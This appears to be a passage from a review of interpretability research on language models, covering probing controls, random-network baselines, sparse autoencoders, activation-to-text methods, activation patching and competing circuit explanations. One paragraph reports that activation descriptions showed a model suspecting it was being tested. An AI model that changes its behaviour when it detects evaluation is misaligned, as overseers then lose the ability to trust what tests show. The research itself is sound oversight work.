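The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the ordinary MLP is nearly as good at memorising nonsense, so its accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in an accessible form. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably help.

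Selectivity can also change a conclusion about where a model holds a property. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

Critics accepted the need for a control but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. A probe does best on the control task by purely memorising each word's tag, so the control may not resemble the real task closely enough. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked highly selective by other tests scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task.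 A high control score can come from the activations as well as the probe, if the activations make word identity easy to read.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that includes the effort of extracting a property. The measure is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, and a more complicated probe adds to that number. A probe that memorises thousands of words therefore scores worse than one that finds a simple rule, even if both are equally accurate.

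A control is most useful when it tests for the specific shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation copied from a chain of reasoning would help a model recover an answer. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the real probes scored higher than these controls by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, a gap that position alone cannot explain.

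### What probes find in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in its brain appeared to be related to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of every 1,000 tests will be significant by chance when there is no real effect.

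*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by analysing networks with random weights. In a random version of BERT, some combinations of activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews, and a probe predicted that sentiment better than chance. The correlations have the same cause as the salmon result, and a standard correction would remove them. The probe's success needs a different explanation, because a probe can perform far above chance and still reveal nothing about training.

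A probe can be accurate on a random network because random layers can preserve information about their input. Every occurrence of "awful" starts as the same list of numbers, and some trace of that list survives the random layers. The probe can learn from its own training that reviews with this trace tend to be negative.

The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with many randomised copies, not with random guessing. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on *B* copies and calculates

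*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 100 copies does as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, *p* is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the result gives little reason to credit the training. Twenty copies are enough to reach the 5% level if none does as well.

With 100 copies, the test gave different answers for three properties:

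- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Later layers showed an upward trend, and with only 1,000 sentences the test could have missed a modest effect.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers still contain the information, but much of it was already available from the words themselves.
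- For the latitude and longitude of places, the copies kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small open model, and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The last random layer gave about 38%, and the final trained layers did better than the random ones.

Comparing the model with a fully randomised copy tests whether training made any difference to the score. If the copy keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison tests whether the later layers added anything. In the place-name example, the embeddings contained much of the geographic information before any layer had processed them.

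The paper also argues more broadly that researchers should report what they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured success and how uncertain their results are. If several probes fit the data equally well, researchers should report all the explanations that remain possible. These requirements are sensible, but the paper itself calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. A trained model can easily beat every random copy without using the property. The paper counts it as an error of interpretation to show that a property can be decoded and then report that the network computes it.

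### Decoded information and used information

A probe can perfectly decode information that a model doesn't use. For example, a model might have two activations, *a* and *b*, that are both +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" equals 3*a*. A probe on *b* identifies plural and singular subjects with 100% accuracy, but setting *b* to zero doesn't change the logit difference, while setting *a* to zero makes it 0.

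Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's activations and watching its word predictions. They trained a linear probe for the property and erased the directions it relied on. For a single direction *w*, this replaces *h* with

*h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*,

which leaves nothing for that probe to read. They then trained another probe on what remained, and continued until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. The repetition is necessary because a model may store a property more than once. In the small example, the first probe might rely only on *b*, and the erasure would then miss the copy that matters.

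Removing any large part of the activations will damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the words it was predicting, so it got about 94% of them right before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
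| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing the boundary information slightly improved the model's word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a model need not use the information a probe can read.

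There is good evidence that BERT uses information about parts of speech, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than the fall from 94% to 7% suggests. The procedure removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions in this version of BERT, and removing as many at random did almost as much damage.

The result for phrase boundaries covers only the last step before the prediction, and BERT may have used the boundaries earlier. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training. Removing the information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word from its context.

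*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later found the original removal method imprecise and compared it with two more precise ones. One, mean projection, erases only the directions that separate the average activations for each label. Random removal did more harm than the original method in two of three cases, but never more than either alternative. All three methods target information that a linear probe can read, so a property could survive in another form.

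A probe result alone therefore describes an internal state and, at best, helps researchers look for an explanation. Elazar and colleagues overstate what a probe can rule out when they say that a model cannot use information if a probe performs at chance, because a linear probe may miss information stored in another form.

If removing the property changes the output, and suitable random removals do not, a researcher can say that the behaviour depends on those directions. That is part of an explanation, but it doesn't describe the steps between the property and the output. Lakretz and colleagues' study of the gates and output weights largely did describe such steps.

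### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions from the activations, without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for. It approximates a list of activations *x* as

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where each *d* is a learned direction and each *z* is how strongly that direction is present. (Most versions also add a constant.) In its standard form, training minimises the average of

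‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activations. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the *z* values at zero, and λ sets its weight.

In the layer with two neurons, the activations (0.71, 0.71) could come from French text at a strength of 1, or from a plural noun and a past-tense verb at 0.71 each. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and about 1.4λ for the second, so training favours "French". If the text is English with a plural and a past tense at the same position, the SAE gives the wrong answer. The method assumes that each position involves only a few features.

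To label a learned feature, researchers read the passages where it is most active, or have a language model do so. A second language model can then use the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the accuracy of its predictions gives an interpretability score. Researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small transformers in 2023, and later trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. These features are often easier to label than neurons.

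Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

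They also trained SAEs on real models while keeping important parts of the SAEs at or near random values. If the standard tests detect meaningful features, these restricted SAEs should score much worse than fully trained ones.

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
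| Changing a fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one of the restricted versions, each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction of length 1 could then acquire a learned part of length up to 0.6, which leaves room for real learning. The comparison shows that the tests cannot distinguish SAEs that ought to differ, but it does not show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

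An audit of the tests supports the same conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds. On one version of a test called Targeted Probe Perturbation, the average score was 0.094, and a difference between two single runs had to reach 0.083 to be reliable. On another version, scores fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The most reliable test used 113 datasets, but even that test separated variants of the same design poorly.

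Chanin found that two runs had to differ by 0.035 to be compared reliably on a test for reading a property from a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap, 0.03, on a similar test. Such results give no strong reason to prefer the fully trained SAE or to conclude that the two SAEs are equal.

Studies from 2025 raised further doubts about SAEs. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues that questioned the quality of SAEs compared with supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples as probes do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. So a readable label may describe a pattern in the text that any network would preserve. If a researcher already knows which property to look for, a simple probe is the obvious baseline. SAEs are more useful for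 suggesting properties nobody had thought to label, as long as someone then tests those properties another way.

### Putting activations into words

An SAE describes an activation with a fixed list of features. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 describe it in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a short text, and another copy to turn the text back into an activation. Training minimises

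‖*h* − *R*(text)‖²,

where *h* is the original activation and *R*(text) is the reconstruction. The first model learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction. The finished systems explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable partly by first training both models on summaries of the passages that produced the activations. A false sentence on the right subject can still help the reconstruction, which may be why the descriptions contain invented details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might mention a king who isn't in it. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and so were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens.

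A description can be inaccurate even if it produces a good reconstruction, so the researchers checked some descriptions by intervening on the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's internal state. When the intervention was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time. This supports the claim that the model had represented its rhyme in advance, but it does not show that every statement in the description was correct.

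In another case, the descriptions led researchers to a possible cause in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in one prompt, the model still answered in Russian, so that word was not the sole cause. They then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. These faulty examples plausibly explain the behavior, and retraining without them could test that explanation.

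It is harder to check a claim about something the model has not put into words, such as a suspicion that someone is testing it. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Accurate descriptions would show this pattern, but so would descriptions that only picked up the artificial style of the tests, whether or not the model used that information.

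The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has a closer connection to the model's output, because its definition includes an effect. For each layer *l*, the researchers calculate

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*ₗ,ₜ,

where *h*ₗ,ₜ is the running sum at position *t* and *h*_final,*t*′ is the final sum at the same or a later position *t*′. They average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ estimates its usual effect on the final sum, and the model's own output table turns the result into a ranked list of words. The list shows what the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

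An average effect may differ from the effect in a particular sentence, and derivatives describe small changes better than large ones. The basic lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. For the cabinet sentence, a list headed by "are" and "were" would suggest that the activation generally makes plural verbs more likely, but it would not show that the model got the plural from "keys" in this case.

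The researchers therefore also changed the activations that the lens picked out. When they suppressed these activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They also predicted that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training what it would say about its reasoning should change how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions, and removing the corresponding representations largely reversed the improvement. The prediction could have failed at either step, so this is stronger evidence that the model uses these representations than any list of words from the lens.

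## Circuits and causal intervention

Researchers change activations while the model runs and measure the effect on the output to find out which components make "are" more likely than "is" when the subject is plural. They then assemble the components that matter, and the connections between them, into a circuit.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. It needs two sentences that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", and call the first sentence clean and the second corrupted. For the version with "to", a researcher would:

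1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its activations. Suppose the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" comes to 3.0.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet". Suppose the gap is now −1.0, so the model prefers "is".
3. Run the second sentence again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at "cabinet", with the value saved from the first run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
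4. Measure the gap again. Suppose it is 2.0.

The normalised effect of the activation is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75.

This one activation restores three quarters of the difference between the two runs, even though the word in the prompt is still "key". An effect of 0 would mean that the activation restored none of the difference, and an effect of 1 that it restored all of it.

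Researchers can repeat the procedure at every layer and position to see where the information travels. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the noun, so patching the running sum has an effect of 1 at the noun and 0 at "cabinet". After the last layer, the effect is 0 at the noun and 1 at "cabinet", because the model predicts the verb from the sum at "cabinet". Attention heads carry the noun's grammatical number to "cabinet" in the layers where the effect moves from one position to the other.

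The direction of copying also matters. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can disagree when two heads carry the same information:

| Case | Share of the gap restored by one clean head | Share of the gap lost to one corrupted head |
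|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 | 0 |
| Both heads are necessary | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who tested one head at a time, in one direction, would miss both heads in one of these cases. Researchers therefore can't identify a circuit simply by adding up the effects of individual heads.

### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers were extracting simple automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s, work that Barez and colleagues see as a forerunner of circuit research. Most early causal studies of language models looked at single locations. According to Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, this changed in 2022, when a few studies tried to follow a whole task from input to output.

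The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences that stop just before a recipient's name. One such sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

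Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. It changes what a head sends along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the logits, without changing the head's influence through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences that contain three unrelated names and have no single correct answer.

Three heads in the later layers did the most to directly raise the correct name's score. They attended mainly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that direct this attention and found four that steer it away from "John". Those four depend on earlier heads, some of them induction heads, that detect that "John" has already appeared. Together, the heads carry out a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards any that occur twice,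 and outputs the one that is left.

The network was more complicated than the algorithm. Two heads made the correct name less likely. When the researchers disabled the three copying heads, the logit gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The final circuit had 26 heads, including eight of these backups.

### Three tests of a circuit

To test a circuit *C*, Wang and colleagues knocked out every attention head outside it and measured the remaining average logit gap, *F*(*C*). They set the excluded heads to their average activation on the sentences with three names, because setting them to zero can do damage of its own. With *M* for the whole model and *K* for any set of components in the circuit, their three criteria were:

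| Criterion | What must hold | Result for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*) | The circuit keeps 87% of the gap |
| Completeness | Removing any *K* leaves the circuit and the model with similar gaps | Differences were small for random sets, but reached 3.09 for sets chosen to maximise them |
| Minimality | Each component makes a difference once some *K* is gone | Every head changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size |

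Completeness tests whether a proposed explanation misses redundant circuits. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for agreement, either of which produces a gap of 3.0, and the explanation includes only the first. That circuit is perfectly faithful by itself. But removing its components leaves nothing of the explanation, while the second circuit still gives the model a gap of 3.0.

Faithfulness was an easy test. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the answer was about as faithful as the full one, but failed the completeness test even on random sets. The full circuit failed the hardest version of that test, in which some removals produced a difference almost as large as the original gap. The full circuit also covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after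 the first layer.

Later researchers have often skipped the completeness test, which this circuit failed. Tigges and colleagues call the test complex and resource-intensive, and no definitive alternative has emerged. Many published circuits have therefore passed only a weaker test.

### Finding circuits automatically

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output, so testing each one separately is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from

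effect ≈ (*a*_clean − *a*_corrupted) · ∂*m*/∂*a*,

where *a* is the activation passing along a connection and *m* is the behaviour measured, such as the gap between "are" and "is". If an activation differs by 0.5 between the two runs and the gap changes by 2 for each unit of that activation, the estimated effect is 1.0. The estimate can be poor when the effect is far from linear. Tigges and colleagues used a refined version, then kept the highest-scoring connections until the circuit reached at least 80% of the model's performance.

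A circuit made of attention heads shows where a computation happens, but a head can do several jobs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) instead built circuits from features learned by sparse autoencoders. For one task, subject–verb agreement, the circuit in the small model Pythia-70M included features that respond to the subject's number, features that detect the start of a phrase such as "to the cabinet", and features that promote singular or plural verbs. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

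This is closer to an explanation in words than a list of heads is. It also tests the features causally, which reading their labels does not do. However, the doubts about sparse autoencoders still apply to the labels, and any part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no label.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied a related method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with a large set of learned features and drew an attribution graph for each prompt, showing how strongly each active feature affected later features and the output. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

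The researchers found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore selected successes, and the method may not work on a new prompt. The graphs also take the attention patterns of the original run as given. For the cabinet sentence, such a graph could show that a plural feature at "keys" made "are" more likely, but not why a head at "cabinet" attended to "keys".

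### Do circuits last through training and across sizes?

Most circuit studies examine one model at the end of its training. Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits for four tasks, including subject-verb agreement, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training.

Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the correct name in the indirect-object task after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the model's performance held up because other heads did the same job. To test whether the algorithm also persisted, the researchers identified its steps at the end of training and measured how much each one mattered at earlier checkpoints. The heads in the last step accounted for over 70% of the effect on the output, and the scores for the earlier steps were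 generally above 50%. These measures did not change dramatically after the circuit formed.

The same steps appeared in the larger models, with some differences. All but the smallest model in this comparison had separate heads for detecting duplicate names. Certain heads that lower the probability of repeated words helped the Pythia models choose the right name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small had made the right name less likely.

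These results support a claim about the algorithm and count against the same claim about particular heads. However, they cover only one algorithm. For agreement, Tigges and colleagues measured which components belonged to the circuit and how large it was, but did not work out what the components did. A score of 50% also means that other processes could supply the rest of the effect. The Pythia models all share a design and training data, so the similarity between sizes may not extend to other model families.

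### Do circuits predict behaviour on new inputs?

If GPT-2 small discards repeated names, repeating the correct name should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely than the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the increase did not come from simply adding a sentence. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the circuit did predict which repeated name would cause errors.

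The algorithm predicts more than confusion, however. With both names repeated, it discards both and has no answer left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the model still made the correct name about eight times as probable as the wrong one. They also ran the original circuit alone on the new sentences:

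| Sentences | Logit gap, whole model | Logit gap, original circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Correct name appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Correct name appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. Only "John" occurs twice in the original sentences, so the circuit included only the connections that carry information about the repetition of "John". The new sentences also repeat "Mary", but the test knocked out all the other connections, so the circuit received no information about that repetition and discarded only "John". Its high performance therefore indicated that it was the wrong circuit for these sentences.

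When the researchers searched for a new circuit for the sentences with "Mary" twice, they found the same heads with ten extra connections, which carry the information that "Mary" is repeated. They also found that one early head favours whichever name comes first. This is consistent with the model's logit gap, which was 2.8 when the correct name came first and 1.2 when it came second. The list of heads generalised well, but the three-step algorithm predicted the model's answers wrongly once three words were added.

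*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that also aims at prediction. Entrants receive a mathematics problem that a model has solved and must judge whether it will still succeed when the problem changes in specified ways. They may use the model's internal states. In early trials on one 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence 69%. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so the probe could be only slightly better than guessing. Neither method uses a circuit, but the contest gives circuit researchers a useful target, because a correct account of how a model solved a problem should help to predict when it will fail.

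### Many explanations of a tiny network

When a circuit passes its tests, other circuits may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this by training networks small enough that they could examine every possible circuit. The networks computed logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The same neuron can often stand for different logical steps, depending on where the researcher draws the line between 0 and 1. Take a neuron that adds the two inputs:

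| Inputs | Activation | Reading if the line is at 0.5 | Reading if the line is at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "or" if the line is at 0.5 and "and" if it is at 1.5. The interpretations of different neurons must be consistent from layer to layer, which rules out some combinations but leaves many.

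Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly in one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, which makes about 45,500 explanations. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

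The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell as networks had to learn more functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

A network with only four possible inputs offers few ways to tell rival explanations apart, so these numbers can't be applied to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

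### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rivals in a real language model by making the search avoid circuits it had already found. Their program gives every connection in GPT-2 an adjustable score that determines whether to keep it. Training then minimises

*L* = *L*_fidelity + λ₁*L*_sparsity + λ₂*L*_completeness + λ₃*L*_overlap.

The first term rewards circuits that perform the task, and the second rewards small ones. The completeness term rewards circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail, which is a simpler test than Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. The overlap term penalises connections that belong to an earlier circuit. Connections outside the circuit carry zero, so the circuit has to work by itself.

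For the indirect-object task, the program found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the correct name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Across 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy but shared only 11 connections. The researchers found similar pairs for other tasks, including determiner-noun agreement. Standard search methods were also unstable. With attribution patching, changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit.

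Chen, Jin and colleagues explain this by the number of possible circuits. A model's output is roughly a sum of many contributions, and different subsets can add up to nearly the same total. The number of ways to choose 1,000 connections from 32,500 has more than 1,900 digits, so it would be surprising if only one worked.

The results clearly show that a circuit can be small, accurate and sufficient by itself without being unique. It is less certain whether the intact model uses all these circuits. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing. Evidently, the second circuit either doesn't work when the other 30,000 or so connections are also active or depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first. Its success in isolation is therefore weak evidence that it performs the task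 in the intact model.

The overlap is also larger than chance would predict. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, half the number observed, and 20 random sets would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, and just three of those 11 reached 86.7%.

Those three connections show how misleading a circuit in isolation can be. They lead from the input through the first MLP to a single attention head, and from there to the output. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this head was one of two that pushed against the correct name. The circuit keeps the connection that determines what the head copies but not those that determine where it attends, so the head presumably attends to every word equally. If it lowers the probability of each name it attends to, it would then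 lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, which favours "Mary". This would produce the right answer, but the head doesn't behave this way in the intact model.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that even these three connections are dispensable. Their search for a circuit without these connections failed on the full task but succeeded when they separated the sentences by the order of the names. But that split makes the task easier, because if the correct name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without identifying the indirect object.

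### Three replies to non-uniqueness

One response is to set stricter requirements for a circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help, since a circuit with one more component may be just as good. Chen, Jin and colleagues' own results suggest that stricter tests reduce the problem. With one search method, the lowest overlap between circuits for the indirect-object task was 6% when a circuit only had to favour the correct name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every word. The researchers regard the higher overlap as only apparent stability, produced by matching the whole output. But a circuit meant to explain the model should reproduce more of its behaviour than a choice between two names, so the stricter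 test is more relevant, although it still does not single out one circuit.

Shared benchmarks are another response. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark introduced by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, lets researchers compare methods for finding circuits and the variables inside them on the same models and tasks. According to Štefánik and colleagues, InterpBench uses partly artificial transformers with known circuits, so researchers can check whether a method's answer is right. Chen, Jin and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume what is in dispute, because MIB favours the smallest circuit that performs well and InterpBench rewards finding the planted one. The objection is stronger against MIB, because a method that reports something other than a planted circuit has missed a mechanism known to be there. But finding a planted circuit can't show that an ordinary model has only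 one circuit.

Researchers can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results. They also note that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control a model. Chen, Jin and colleagues likewise regard each circuit as one valid way of performing a task, not as the mechanism behind it.

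This is reasonable for the claim that a circuit is sufficient, since many circuits can be sufficient at once. It doesn't work for the claim that the intact model relies on one particular head and not another, because patching each head in the intact model can show which one it relies on. For the cabinet sentence, two circuits might both produce "are" with the rest of the network switched off. If copying the first circuit's activations from the "key" run into the full model reverses the preference, and copying the second's has no effect, the first is a much better explanation of the behaviour. The second could still be a backup, which a researcher could test by disabling the first.

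### What a well-tested circuit adds

A behavioural study can change only the text, so it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that choose the same verb in every sentence. Patching can put the network into a state that no sentence produces, with "key" as the subject and the plural signal from "keys" in one head. If the network's verb preference then changes as the proposed circuit predicts, and comparable changes elsewhere have no such effect, this is evidence that the head carries the subject's number to the verb.

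The evidence applies to the sentences tested and the components the researcher changed. It does not explain why training produced the circuit. Tigges and colleagues found that the heads for copying names appeared just before or while performance on the indirect-object task rose, at similar points in training for models of different sizes. They suggest that a task's frequency in the training text may determine when models learn it. All their models saw the same text, so the study could not test this. A researcher would have to train new models on text with more or fewer indirect-object sentences and see whether the heads appeared sooner or later.

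## Broad and narrow definitions tested on the same cases

Almost everyone would call the search for circuits interpretability research. Researchers disagree about work that never looks inside a network, such as filtering a dataset or fitting a curve to the loss, and about tools that use a network's internal states without explaining them. Michaelov and colleagues' definition is one of several in use. Applying these definitions to the same examples shows where they differ.

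### The rival definitions

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton pointed out that people use "interpretability" to mean several things. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, summarise his main distinction as between transparency, which means understanding how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which means explaining its decisions after the fact. A short list of if-then rules is transparent because a person can follow it from start to finish, while a saliency map is post-hoc because someone draws it for a model that already exists.

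Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) define interpreting a model as explaining it in terms that a human understands. "The model matched the verb to 'keys'" would meet this definition, but an accurate list of a thousand connections would not, at least until someone said what the connections do. They also sorted tests of explanations by how much people take part in them. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme as running from experts doing their real work, through lay people doing simplified tasks, to automatic measures that involve nobody.

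Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) use a much wider definition in *From Insights to Actions*. They count as "interpretability and analysis" research every paper that aims at a deeper understanding of the behaviour or inner workings of language-processing systems. That includes explanations of single predictions, studies of what happens during pretraining, and work on the limitations of existing models. They concede that nearly every scientific paper contains some analysis, but say they mean papers whose main contribution is mostly an analysis.

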